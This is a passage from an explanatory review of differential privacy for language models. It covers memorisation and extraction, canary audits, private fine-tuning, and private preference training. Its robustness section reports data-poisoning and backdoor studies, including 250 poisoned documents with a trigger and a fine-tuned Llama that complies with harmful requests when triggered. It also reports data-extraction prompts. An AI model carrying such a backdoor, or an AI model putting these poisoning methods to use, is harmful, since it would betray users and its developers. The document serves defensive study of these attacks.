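Private training also favours small models trained on a great deal of text. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter. McKenna and colleagues found that 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter is typically best when ε is between 1 and 10, and VaultGemma used about 53,000. By the usual approximation, its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, enough to train a model with about 50 billion parameters under the 20-token rule.

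Weakening the guarantee does not quickly remove this drawback. At ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters still resembled the ratio for ε = 1 more than the ratio for training without noise. However, good planning can greatly reduce the computation needed. McKenna and colleagues' settings achieved similar results to some plausible alternatives with 5 to 100 times less computation.

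The experiments used small models that fill in missing words, so the laws might have failed for a larger model that writes text. They held up well for VaultGemma, whose final error was within 1% of what Google's researchers predicted after refining the method.

### A harder test of VaultGemma

Google tested VaultGemma on randomly chosen passages, most of which probably appeared only once or a few times in the training data. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) instead uses text that a model would be likely to memorise. Its 14,460 sequences come from a benchmark based on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each sequence appears at least five times in the Pile, and its first half has only one continuation there. The study excludes continuations that merely repeat themselves or copy the prompt.

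| Model | Exact | Within 10% | Exact in at least one of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | Not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | Not reported |

VaultGemma completed about 30% fewer sequences than the two models closest to it. Private training may not account for all of that difference. Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters, and larger models memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is similar in size to VaultGemma, but Meta trained it on different data.

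This result is consistent with Google's guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. Google explains in its announcement of *VaultGemma* that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many.

Five copies alone would not explain the result, because applying the guarantee five times still keeps the chance of reciting an unguessable text below one in a million. At thirteen copies, the guarantee no longer limits that chance. Google included some documents up to seven times, so a text with five copies in the source material could have appeared as many as 35 times in training.

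The study has two main weaknesses. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they couldn't check whether it contained these sequences or how often. They also didn't test comparable text that the model had never seen, so they couldn't tell how many of the completions were guesses. The OLMo experiment suggests that a model very rarely guesses 50 tokens of Wikipedia text exactly, but the Pile also contains code and standard legal notices, which may be much easier to predict.

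In one example, VaultGemma was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of 40 characters, and produced the second half. Those 20 characters have about 10²⁴ possible values, so the model almost certainly memorised the string. A hash isn't personal data, but an account number repeated often in the training data could leak in the same way.

Diwan and colleagues also tried to get personal information without knowing any of the training text. They sent 200 prompts such as "Email address of Alice is", and in two cases a web search confirmed that the answer matched a real person. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence of memorisation. They used only six templates and ten first names, and under their settings the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the 200 prompts could produce at most 60 different answers. A model that knows how a large employer forms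 its email addresses could also produce a real one by chance if the name is common.

### Estimating leakage from below

To audit a model's privacy, an auditor attacks it and calculates a lower bound on ε from how well the attack worked, then compares that bound with the stated ε. The auditor usually creates artificial records, called canaries, such as sentences containing random numbers, and tosses a coin to decide whether to add each one to the training data. After training, the auditor runs a membership inference attack to guess which canaries were included.

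The calculation uses the inequality that defines differential privacy. Let TPR be the share of included canaries that the attack correctly flags, and FPR the share of excluded ones that it wrongly flags. The guarantee requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, and rearranging this gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If an attack flags 30% of the included canaries and 1% of the excluded ones, and δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln(30), or about 3.4. A developer who claimed an ε of 2 would have made a mistake, unless the auditor's sample was unrepresentative. Auditors allow for chance by using the cautious end of a confidence interval for each rate, and they need more elaborate statistics if all the canaries go into a single training run.

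The number of canaries limits how high an ε an audit can detect. Suppose an attack flags every included canary and none of 1,000 excluded ones. The true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 0.3%, so the audit cannot show that ε is above about 5.8. A low result may also just mean that the attack was weak or the canaries were easy to forget. Google's report on VaultGemma contains an extraction test but no estimate of ε from an audit.

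Membership inference and extraction can also give different results for the same model. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted emails and phone numbers, called canaries, in training data and tried both attacks. They measured each attack by how often it ranks a positive case above a negative one, so 50% is chance. In some tests of ordinary models, one membership attack reached over 96% at telling included canaries from excluded ones, but the same kind of attack score reached only 54% at predicting which included canaries the model would reveal. An audit based on membership may therefore detect leakage without identifying the people most at risk.

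### Fine-tuning with and without privacy

Most companies fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on their own data, such as customer emails, rather than training one from scratch. Fine-tuning with differential privacy needs less computation than pretraining with it, but protects only the new data. Google now promotes private fine-tuning to businesses. For example, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do it with JAX Privacy, the open-source software used to train VaultGemma.

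Noor and colleagues compared the same models fine-tuned with and without differential privacy. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 training examples, repeating each one between 1 and 50 times. They fine-tuned four models in three ways: normally, with clipped gradients but no noise, and with full DP-SGD at ε = 5. They then gave each model the text that came before each address or number and checked whether its reply contained the correct one.

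The table shows the smallest number of copies, among those tested, at which a model revealed at least half of the planted items. The last two columns give accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing scores about 33%.

| Model | Copies needed, ordinary | Copies needed, clipping only | Copies needed, private | MNLI, ordinary | MNLI, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
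| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | Over 50 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | Over 50 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | Over 50 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | Over 50 | Over 50 | Over 50 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

The privately fine-tuned models leaked nothing in 9,600 attempts, including 960 on items with 50 copies. Sampling ten random answers for each item also produced no leaks, nor did training with ε = 3 or ε = 8. The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. At ε = 5 and the experiments' δ of 10⁻⁵, it rules out nothing for an item that appears four or more times.

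Clipping alone takes fewer resources and did not reduce accuracy much, but it did not reliably prevent leaks. It delayed leaks from Llama, although the model still leaked every item with 50 copies. For Gemma 3, clipping raised the share of items leaked at 50 copies from 62% to 83%.

After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma revealed 46% of the items with 50 copies, because its privacy guarantee covers only its original training data. A hospital that fine-tuned it the same way on patient records would have no formal protection for those records.

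The experiment probably overstates how much accuracy is lost to differential privacy. To keep the comparison even, Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate and a batch of 64 examples for all three methods. Those settings suit ordinary training, but DP-SGD needs large batches to dilute its noise. A developer who tuned the private runs separately would probably get better accuracy. The shared settings also weaken the evidence on leakage, because a model that has learned little from its training data can't leak much of it. The privately fine-tuned VaultGemma did no better than guessing on MNLI, so the fact that it leaked no phone numbers is weak evidence that differential privacy prevents leaks. The Gemma 2 results are the best evidence that private fine-tuning can prevent leaks and leave a usable model.

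The noise added in differentially private training keeps a model from learning useful facts as well as private ones. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* reports an experiment in which GPT-J-6B was fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles whose topics included new AI products. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the model's claims about these topics were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, but private fine-tuning at ε = 8 left it at 31.6%, so the model had apparently learned nothing reliable about them.

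In a smaller experiment, the same team taught GPT-2 made-up facts about the capitals of fictional places. With ε at 13 or below, the model did not learn a fact even when it appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. This helps explain why Noor and colleagues found no leaks at 50 copies, well past the point where the formal guarantee gives meaningful protection. A company therefore cannot count on differentially private fine-tuning to teach a model its product names while keeping out its customers' names, because the model will learn a product name only if it appears often enough.

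### Whether deduplication or filtering does as much for less

Since repetition causes so much of the leakage, developers could remove the repeats before training. This deduplication takes little computation and adds no noise. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models reproduce a sequence far more often if it appears many times in the training data, and recommended deduplication as a privacy measure.

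The results of Noor and colleagues suggest that removing repeated copies from the training data could work very well against leakage. In one check, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 without differential privacy on the same 50 addresses and numbers, varying how often each was repeated. The model leaked 98% of them when the data held 50 copies of each, 36% with five copies and none with one. Removing the extra copies would have prevented every leak that this attack found, without the loss of accuracy that came with DP-SGD.

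In real data, however, a customer's phone number may appear in an order, a complaint and a delivery note. A program that looks for duplicate documents would keep all three, so the developer would need a filter that removes the number itself. Google applied a filter for personal information to the training data for all its Gemma 2 models. The ordinary ones still reproduced some training text, although Google's test did not measure how much of that text was personal.

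Deduplication also offers no guarantee, and text that appears once can still affect a model enough for membership inference. A clinic therefore has more reason to use differential privacy than a company worried about a chatbot outputting phone numbers, because simply knowing that a patient's record was in the clinic's training data can disclose a diagnosis.

Removing repeated text also works well with differential privacy, because the privacy guarantee is strongest for text that appears once. If Google had removed repeated sequences from VaultGemma's training data, the model's guarantee would have covered much of the text that Diwan and colleagues may have extracted.

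None of these studies trains one model on carefully deduplicated and filtered data and another with DP-SGD, then attacks both to compare them. The falling leakage of successive Gemma models suggests that ordinary methods can reduce leakage substantially. For a general-purpose model trained on public web pages, deduplication and filtering seem the better first step. Training with differential privacy is easier to justify for fine-tuning on sensitive records, where each person's data can count as one unit and there are enough people to keep the noise manageable.

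## Experiments on robustness and fairness: where private training helps and where it harms

Supporters of private training often say it has benefits beyond privacy. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, for instance, say it makes models more robust. If so, developers who accept lower accuracy for privacy also get some protection against sabotage. Experiments support this when attackers plant only a few records in the training data. Results are mixed for hostile inputs to a finished model. Private training also often reduces accuracy more for small groups than for large ones.

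### How many documents an attacker needs

Data poisoning can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase the attacker chose. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage, which would make large models very hard to poison.

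The experiment used 72 language models, trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, the trigger, and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

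Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

A guarantee for single records does not rule out such an attack. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them would fill at least 410 of VaultGemma's 1,024-token sequences. The model's guarantee places no limit on the combined effect of thirteen or more sequences.

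The finding is encouraging for private training in one respect. If the batch size, noise and number of steps stay the same, a larger corpus gives each record a smaller chance of entering a batch, which lowers ε. If the number of records an attacker needs stays near 250, the group guarantee therefore improves as the corpus grows, whereas an attacker who needed a fixed percentage of the corpus would have to plant more records, which would cancel the benefit. For this to help, the developer would have to use the extra data to lower ε rather than to improve the model, and ε would have to fall far below 2.

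Souly and colleagues did not test whether private training would stop the attack in practice, or whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

### Private training against hidden triggers

The most direct test on a language model comes from Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), whose paper *Amulet* describes a software library for measuring how a defence against one risk affects other risks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 67,349 examples to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of these examples and changed the label to the one an attacker would want. They then measured how often adding "cf" to a test review produced that label.

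They also tested ONION, a filter that deletes words a language model finds out of place. The table shows the attack's success rate.

| Poisoned examples | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 | ONION filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 8.1% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 8.3% |

Private training almost eliminated the backdoor when there were 67 poisoned examples, but it did not help when there were 3,367. With 67 examples, training at ε = 8 lowered accuracy on clean reviews by about 1.5 percentage points. The stronger privacy setting, ε = 1, lowered it by 5.7 points and added little protection against this attack.

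Waheed and colleagues say the pattern follows the theoretical bound that Ma and colleagues proved. Protection does fade as the attacker plants more records, as the bound predicts, but the bound cannot explain the size of the effect. At ε = 1, the bound allows 67 planted records to make an outcome up to e^67 times as likely, which is effectively no limit. Private training therefore stopped an attack that the theorem does not rule out, and a better attack might succeed.

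ONION did better against large attacks because the number of poisoned examples no longer mattered once it had deleted the trigger. It lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. However, a filter that looks for odd words can easily catch "cf", and an ordinary phrase would be harder to detect. DP-SGD needs no assumption about what the trigger looks like. A developer can use both, since ONION cleans the text and DP-SGD changes how the model learns from it.

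Earlier experiments with smaller models also found that private training can work well, depending on the attack. In *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested nine combinations of model and dataset, using the phrase "differential privacy" as the trigger. In six of them, clipping or noise brought the attack's success rate below 5% while reducing accuracy by less than 5%. In one of the best cases, clipping cut the success rate from 94.9% to 0.8% and accuracy by 0.5%. The defence was weaker for BERT, the most advanced of the three models, where attacks still succeeded 31% to 45% of the time even with clipping and noise together.

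Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, used a small patch in the corner of a photograph as the trigger. When they poisoned 10% of the images in one class, DP-SGD at ε = 2 kept the attack's success rate at or below 1%. The model's accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 91.2% for ordinary training. The result depended heavily on the settings, and the attack could still succeed with a low learning rate, heavy noise and tight clipping. Razmi and colleagues suspect that in those runs the model had barely learned the ordinary images but had still picked up the striking, repeated patch.

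Some attackers try to make the model misclassify one particular input, without using a trigger. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested attacks that plant a single image designed to look harmless. On the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, clipping and noise reduced the attacks' success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 15% of its accuracy. The defence worked better on pictures of clothing, where clipping alone reduced the success rate to 1.3% and the model lost 4% of its accuracy.

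In a separate test on shopping records, the attacker could plant several records. Clipping forced the attacker to use more of them, but the attack still succeeded over 94% of the time. The defence also failed against a strong attack on overall accuracy. With many poisoned records, accuracy fell by 17.8% under ordinary training and by 21.7% under one clipping setting.

*Witches' Brew* (2020) reports the least favourable result for private training of image models. Its attack makes small changes to many training images that leave them looking clean. On CIFAR-10, reducing the attack's success below 15% required enough noise to lower accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Attacks with crude triggers tend to produce unusually large gradients, which clipping shrinks. Clipping has less effect on poisoned images whose gradients resemble those of clean images, so the defender has to rely on noise,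 which also harms normal learning.

### Whether privacy or clipping stops the attack

Clipping alone does not make training differentially private, so its success as a defence is not necessarily evidence that differential privacy works as one. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that many of their useful settings gave no meaningful privacy. Xu and colleagues used a noise multiplier of only 0.005 in two of their three tests that combined clipping and noise, compared with 0.61 for VaultGemma. Adding noise to clipping still helped in those tests. For BERT on film reviews, the attack succeeded 50% of the time with clipping alone, 91% with noise alone and 34% with both.

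Oprea and Jagielski (2021) argue in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* that differential privacy itself is not a defence. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s. Instead of DP-SGD, they used a private method that adds a random term to the error function, which let them study privacy without clipping. The attacker planted five mislabelled copies of a test image in the training data.

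Each defence's score is 0 if the attack caused no damage and 1 if it caused as much damage as with no defence. Private training typically scored 9 at ε = 2 and 27 at ε = 0.5, much worse than no defence. Clipping without noise beat ordinary training in 45% to 60% of cases at the three looser settings tested.

However, their vulnerability score includes errors caused by the privacy noise as well as by the poisoning, because it compares a private model trained on poisoned data with an ordinary model trained on clean data. The score therefore doesn't show that the attacker gained more control over the private model. It still makes sense for someone who depends on the classifier, because a wrong answer is equally harmful whatever caused it. Oprea and Jagielski also found that the images most vulnerable to poisoning were usually the ones that private training misclassified anyway.

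Results from another technique, PATE, suggest that limiting each record's influence matters more than adding noise. PATE trains many "teacher" models on separate portions of the data and uses their noisy votes to train a final model. In experiments by Razmi and colleagues, it resisted backdoors best without noise, a setting that gives no privacy guarantee. If an attacker's records reach only a few teachers, the others can outvote them.

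The results of Waheed and colleagues at ε = 1, a strong formal guarantee, weaken the claim that settings with real privacy cannot help against poisoning. But they compared DP-SGD with ordinary training, which does not separate the effect of noise from that of clipping. Developers who care only about poisoning should therefore try clipping or separate teachers before full privacy, while those who already need privacy get whatever protection it brings without extra work.

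### Certificates for poisoned data

Unlike clipping, noise allows a proof of robustness. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses DP-SGD to certify individual predictions against attackers who add or remove up to a given number of training records. The developer trains many models on the same data and counts how often each label wins. PixelDP's limit applies again, with training records in place of pixels. If the leading label wins with probability p, the attack cannot push that probability below (p − δ) / e^ε, where ε and δ are the values for the whole group of changed records. With two possible labels, the prediction is certain to survive if this lower bound exceeds one half. For example, if p = 0.95, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.55, so the developer can certify the prediction. If p were 0.80, the bound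 would be about 0.45, which is too low to certify it.

The method improves on this simple calculation by using the smallest valid δ for each ε and by treating additions and removals separately. It can also combine the training guarantee with PixelDP-style noise on the test image, so that one certificate covers both the planted records and the trigger.

The experiments covered only handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Estimating p requires training many models, which is practical for small image classifiers but would take an enormous amount of compute for a large language model.

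### Attacks that private training does and doesn't cover

How well private training protects against an attack depends on the attack's source as well as its size. In federated learning, users' devices train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes to a central server, which combines them. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies a dishonest server that reconstructs information from those changes and plants a backdoor. Clipping the users' changes and adding noise made the reconstruction less accurate, but roughly halved the average quality score of the model's answers. The backdoor remained, because limiting each user's influence does not constrain a server that acts afterwards.

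Private training protects much better against poisoning meant to expose other people's data than against poisoning meant to change the model's behaviour. *Truth Serum* (2022) shows that planted records can make a model leak more about other people's data. The differential privacy guarantee still holds, because it covers every possible dataset, including a poisoned one. If a hospital uses DP-SGD with each patient's data as one record, an attacker can plant a thousand false records without weakening the guarantee for a real patient, even if those records change how the model behaves.

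### Hostile inputs to a finished model

DP-SGD gives no guarantee against adversarial inputs, so experiments have to test how it affects robustness to them. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change moves the image across the boundary between two labels. The noise added in training could place that boundary closer to ordinary images, making attacks easier, or the limit on each example's influence could produce a smoother model that is harder to attack.

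Nurislam Tursynbek and colleagues reported in 2020 that privately trained networks could be more vulnerable to adversarial attacks than ordinary ones. Franziska Boenisch and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021 after trying a wider range of attacks. They also found that certain combinations of clipping and noise make a private model look more robust than it is. Many attacks use the model's gradients to work out how to change an image, and these combinations leave gradients that are little use for this. Those attacks then fail, but attacks that don't use gradients may still succeed.

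Yuan Zhang and Zhiqi Bu argued in 2022 that poor settings explained much of the apparent fragility. They started from a network trained on public images and carefully chose the clipping length, learning rate and private optimiser. At ε = 2, their model classified 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 72% when an attacker could make small changes to them. A comparable model trained without privacy scored 9 percentage points lower under attack. The largest permitted change, if spread evenly over an image, would alter each colour value by about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1.

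This result shows that private training need not make a model fragile. It does not show that private training is a good substitute for methods designed to resist hostile inputs, because the comparison model was not trained with those methods either. The attacks were also much milder than putting a sticker on a road sign.

These experiments used image classifiers and provide little evidence about whether someone can word a prompt to get around a chatbot's refusals. A chatbot learns to refuse from many examples, so limiting the influence of each one does not necessarily make its refusals stronger or weaker.

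### How training for robustness can increase leakage

The usual defence against hostile images is adversarial training. At each step, the developer searches for small changes to the training images that fool the model, then trains it to label the changed images correctly. Liwei Song, Reza Shokri and Prateek Mittal found in 2019 that adversarial training can make membership inference easier.

Adversarial training makes the model fit the area around each training image as well as the image itself, which increases that image's influence on the model. The model may then be much more stable around images it trained on than around new ones, and an attacker can use this difference to guess whether an image was in the training set. Song and colleagues found that robust training increased an attack's advantage over random guessing by up to 4.5 times. With an increase of that size, an attack that would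 be right 55% of the time on an ordinary model would be right about 72% of the time.

The effect doesn't extend to every kind of privacy attack. Waheed and colleagues tested whether adversarial training makes it easier to infer a hidden attribute, such as race or sex, from a model's outputs. The attack's accuracy rose by only about two percentage points on census records. Results on photographs of faces were inconsistent, and some of the adversarially trained models were still easy to fool.

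A developer who trains a medical image classifier for robustness should therefore repeat the privacy tests afterwards. Combining adversarial training with DP-SGD would restore a formal limit on membership inference, but it would also have the drawbacks of both methods.

### Why small groups lose more accuracy

Private training can also change who benefits from a model. In an invented batch of 100 records, 90 come from a large group that the model already handles well, so their gradients are short, with length 0.5. The other 10 come from a small group that it handles badly, and their gradients have length 5. Within each group, all the gradients point the same way.

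Without clipping, the large group contributes 45 to the total and the small group 50. Clipping to a length of 1 leaves the large group's contribution at 45 but cuts the small group's to 10, so the model learns much more slowly from the people it serves worst. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 in each direction, it is as large as the small group's clipped contribution, while the large group's is 4.5 times the noise.

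In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a model to classify gender from 30,000 photographs of faces, only 500 of which showed people with darker skin. Private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces, widening an existing gap. In a model that classified tweets by sentiment, it reduced accuracy more for tweets in African-American English. Both results fit Feldman's theoretical argument that limiting memorisation harms accuracy more for small groups.

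Later methods address two ways that clipping can harm some groups. Depeng Xu and colleagues proposed different clipping lengths for different groups, so that a group with long gradients loses less influence. The developer must then know which group each record belongs to, which may itself be sensitive information. Maria Esipova and colleagues traced much of the harm to clipping changing the direction of the average gradient. Their method scales gradients down together where possible, which largely preserves the direction and needs no group labels.

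In the invented batch, dividing every gradient by 5 would give contributions of 9 and 10, the same proportions as before clipping. But the noise would still be 10, so it would obscure what the model could learn from either group. Fairer clipping therefore works best with large batches, where the noise is smaller relative to the contributions.

Starting from a good pretrained model can avoid much of the problem. Leonard Berrada and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that image classifiers pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned privately came within a few percentage points of the accuracy of the best non-private ones. Their private medical classifiers showed no larger accuracy gaps between demographic groups than non-private models did. This is good evidence that private training does not always increase unfairness, but the result depends on the pretrained model already having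 learned features that work for every group. A hospital with an unusual patient population would have to measure accuracy for each group to check this.

### Direction and strength of the effects

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the experiments above.

| Property | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to a few planted records | Usually helps | Moderate: several text and image experiments, with a conflicting result for a simple classifier |
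| Resistance to many planted records | Helps less as the number grows, and eventually not at all | Moderate: theory and experiments agree on the direction |
| Resistance to 250 poisoned documents in pretraining | Unknown | Weak: the guarantee is too loose, and the main study did not test private training |
| Privacy of other people's records in poisoned data | Helps | Strong: the mathematical guarantee covers it |
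| Resistance to hostile inputs | Mixed, depending on settings and pretraining | Moderate for image classifiers, weak for language models |
| Membership privacy after adversarial training | Adversarial training can harm it | Moderate: experiments on image classifiers |
| Accuracy for small groups | Often harms, though good pretraining can prevent a wider gap | Strong that the harm can occur, moderate that pretraining prevents it |

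## Experiments on alignment: training on human preferences with differential privacy

A typical record for preference training contains a prompt, two answers and an annotator's judgement of which is better. A prompt from a real user may describe an illness or a debt. Even if the prompt is public and a model wrote both answers, the judgement can reveal the annotator's views, for instance when the answers take opposite sides on abortion.

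### Whether models reveal their alignment data

Chat models learn from conversations that follow a fixed template, whose special markers usually first appear late in training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave open models only the opening of this template and let them continue. The models wrote questions and answers that often closely matched real training examples.

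The main test drew a million samples from OLMo 2 13B and compared them with the 939,000 examples of good answers that its developers had trained it to imitate. A character-by-character comparison found almost no copying, while comparing the texts' meanings, using a model that converts text into numbers, found at least ten times as much. In one case OLMo reproduced an arithmetic question and its solution but changed the incorrect multiple-choice options, so the character comparison missed the match.

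Barbero and colleagues also recovered exact questions used in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it examples to imitate. A new model they trained on about 930,000 extracted examples roughly matched the original model on most benchmarks but was much worse at following precise instructions.

This is good evidence that alignment data can leak, but weaker evidence of harm to individuals. Leaking a reworded maths problem harms the developer commercially but reveals nothing about a person. The study did not try to extract human preference judgements, and its method works only if the attacker controls the template, which closed chatbots normally prevent.

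Other attacks target preference records directly. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used the scores a model gave to two answers to guess which one an annotator had preferred. Ordinary preference training raised the accuracy of these guesses by 7 to 10 percentage points more for pairs in the training data than for new pairs. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) ran a membership inference attack on three models after ordinary preference training. The attack ranked a training record above an unused one 65% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

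### What each design protects

Developers commonly use one of two methods to train on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict people's judgements, then train the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. DP-SGD can replace the ordinary training algorithm in either method. Other designs add the noise elsewhere, and what the guarantee covers depends on where the noise is added.

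| Design | What the guarantee covers | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Private DPO (Jiang and colleagues) | One judgement | The prompt, the answers, and patterns across a person's judgements |
| DP-SGD on preference records | One prompt with its answers and judgement | Patterns across a person's records |
| Private synthetic data (Gao and Yang) | The same | The same |
| AUP-RLHF, a 2025 method that Gao and Yang describe | All of one person's judgements | The prompts and answers |

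Annotators usually judge many pairs, and the pattern across their judgements can reveal more than any single one. If ε = 0.5 for each judgement, an attacker who starts with even odds can become at most 62% sure of a single judgement. If ten judgements by the same person all reflect one political opinion, group privacy gives ε = 5 for the ten together, and the limit on the attacker's confidence in that opinion rises to 99.3%.

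### Hiding only the judgement

Jiang and colleagues assume that attackers already know the prompts and answers. This assumption suits datasets in which the prompts are public posts and a model wrote the answers, but not records of private conversations.

For each record, DPO calculates a number ψ between 0 and 1, which is high if the model still favours the rejected answer. It then moves the parameters towards the preferred answer by an amount proportional to ψ. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the parameters would have moved along the same line in the opposite direction, by an amount proportional to 1 − ψ. The line depends only on the text, so the private algorithm has to disguise only one number, the signed size of the movement.

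It does this by replacing ψ with one of two values:

- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise

Suppose ψ = 0.5 and ε = 1. The algorithm uses 1.08 with probability 73% and −1.08 with probability 27%. The opposite judgement would swap these probabilities, so neither value is more than e^1 (about 2.7) times as likely under one judgement as under the other, which meets the privacy guarantee without a δ.

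The average of the two values is still 0.5, so the errors tend to cancel over a batch. A simpler method would flip 27% of the judgements before training, much like the coin-flip survey about drug use. The average push towards the preferred answer would be only 0.23, and it would reach zero once ψ fell to 0.27, before the model had fully learned the preference.

The algorithm multiplies each record's error by a random weight. It needs no separate gradient for each record, so it takes about as long as ordinary DPO, whereas DP-SGD took six times as long on a model with 3 billion parameters. Developers usually train a model to imitate the preferred answers before DPO. That step would reveal the judgements, so Jiang and colleagues train the model on both answers equally. They also use each record only once during DPO, because a second pass would double ε.

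The table shows results on Anthropic-HH, a set of 161,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Accuracy is the share of unseen pairs for which training moved the model towards the answer people preferred. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 chose the private model's answers over the ordinary model's.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary DPO | Accuracy, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 0.5 | Wins against ordinary DPO, ε = 0.5 |
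|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 62.5% | 59.8% | 56.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.8% | 63.6% | 59.4% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.2% | 64.9% | 61.1% | 42.7% |

Jiang and colleagues call the performance comparable to ordinary training. That is fair for Qwen and Llama at ε = 1 but seems generous at ε = 0.5, because Qwen lost more than a third of the improvement that ordinary training had made over the 50% expected from guessing. The method also worked on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reached 65.2% at ε = 0.5. At that setting, private training improved the attack that guesses judgements by less than one percentage point.

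When the same team protected whole records with DP-SGD, Qwen2.5 3B reached only 55% accuracy, even at ε = 16. They conclude that standard DP-SGD is unsuitable for this task. But Gao and Yang got much better results with DP-SGD, and the team lists a batch size of 64 for all its experiments, which is small for this method.

### Replacing private records with artificial ones

Gao and Yang protect the whole record by learning what people prefer and then applying those preferences to public prompts. Their method has three steps:

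1. Convert each private prompt and answer into numbers, and subtract the numbers for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. Compress these differences to 20 dimensions and sort them into five groups with similar tastes, using differentially private algorithms for both.
2. Train a small reward model for each group with DP-SGD.
3. Have an existing language model write five answers to each public prompt. Pick a group at random, in proportion to its size, and use its reward model to choose the best and worst answers. These become the preferred and rejected answers in a new record.

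Under the post-processing rule, developers can train any number of models on the artificial records without further privacy loss. The next table shows how often GPT-4o chose a tuned Pythia 2.8B's answers over those people had preferred in the original data.

| Dataset | Before tuning | Real data, no privacy | Real data, DP-SGD, ε = 2 | Artificial data, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 2.1% | 8.2% | 6.2% | 11.0% |
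| Anthropic-HH | 12.1% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 56.5% |
| TL;DR summaries | 11.6% | 64.5% | 62.0% | 68.5% |

Training on the artificial data gave better results than training on the real data even without privacy, so the added noise cannot explain the difference. A stronger model wrote the artificial answers, and Pythia learned by imitating them. On Anthropic-HH, imitation alone brought the score to 55.2%, and training on the preferences added only 1.3 points. Gao and Yang report that their method still outperforms the others when every method uses the same prompts or the same answer-writing model.

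However, the results depend heavily on which model writes the answers. On OpenAssistant at ε = 4, Llama 3 8B won 60.3% of comparisons after training on answers written by a Qwen model, but 42.3% after training on answers written by an instruction-tuned Llama. DP-SGD on the real data gave 45.8%, and ordinary training gave 59.1%. A developer without access to a good answer-writing model might therefore do better with the real records.

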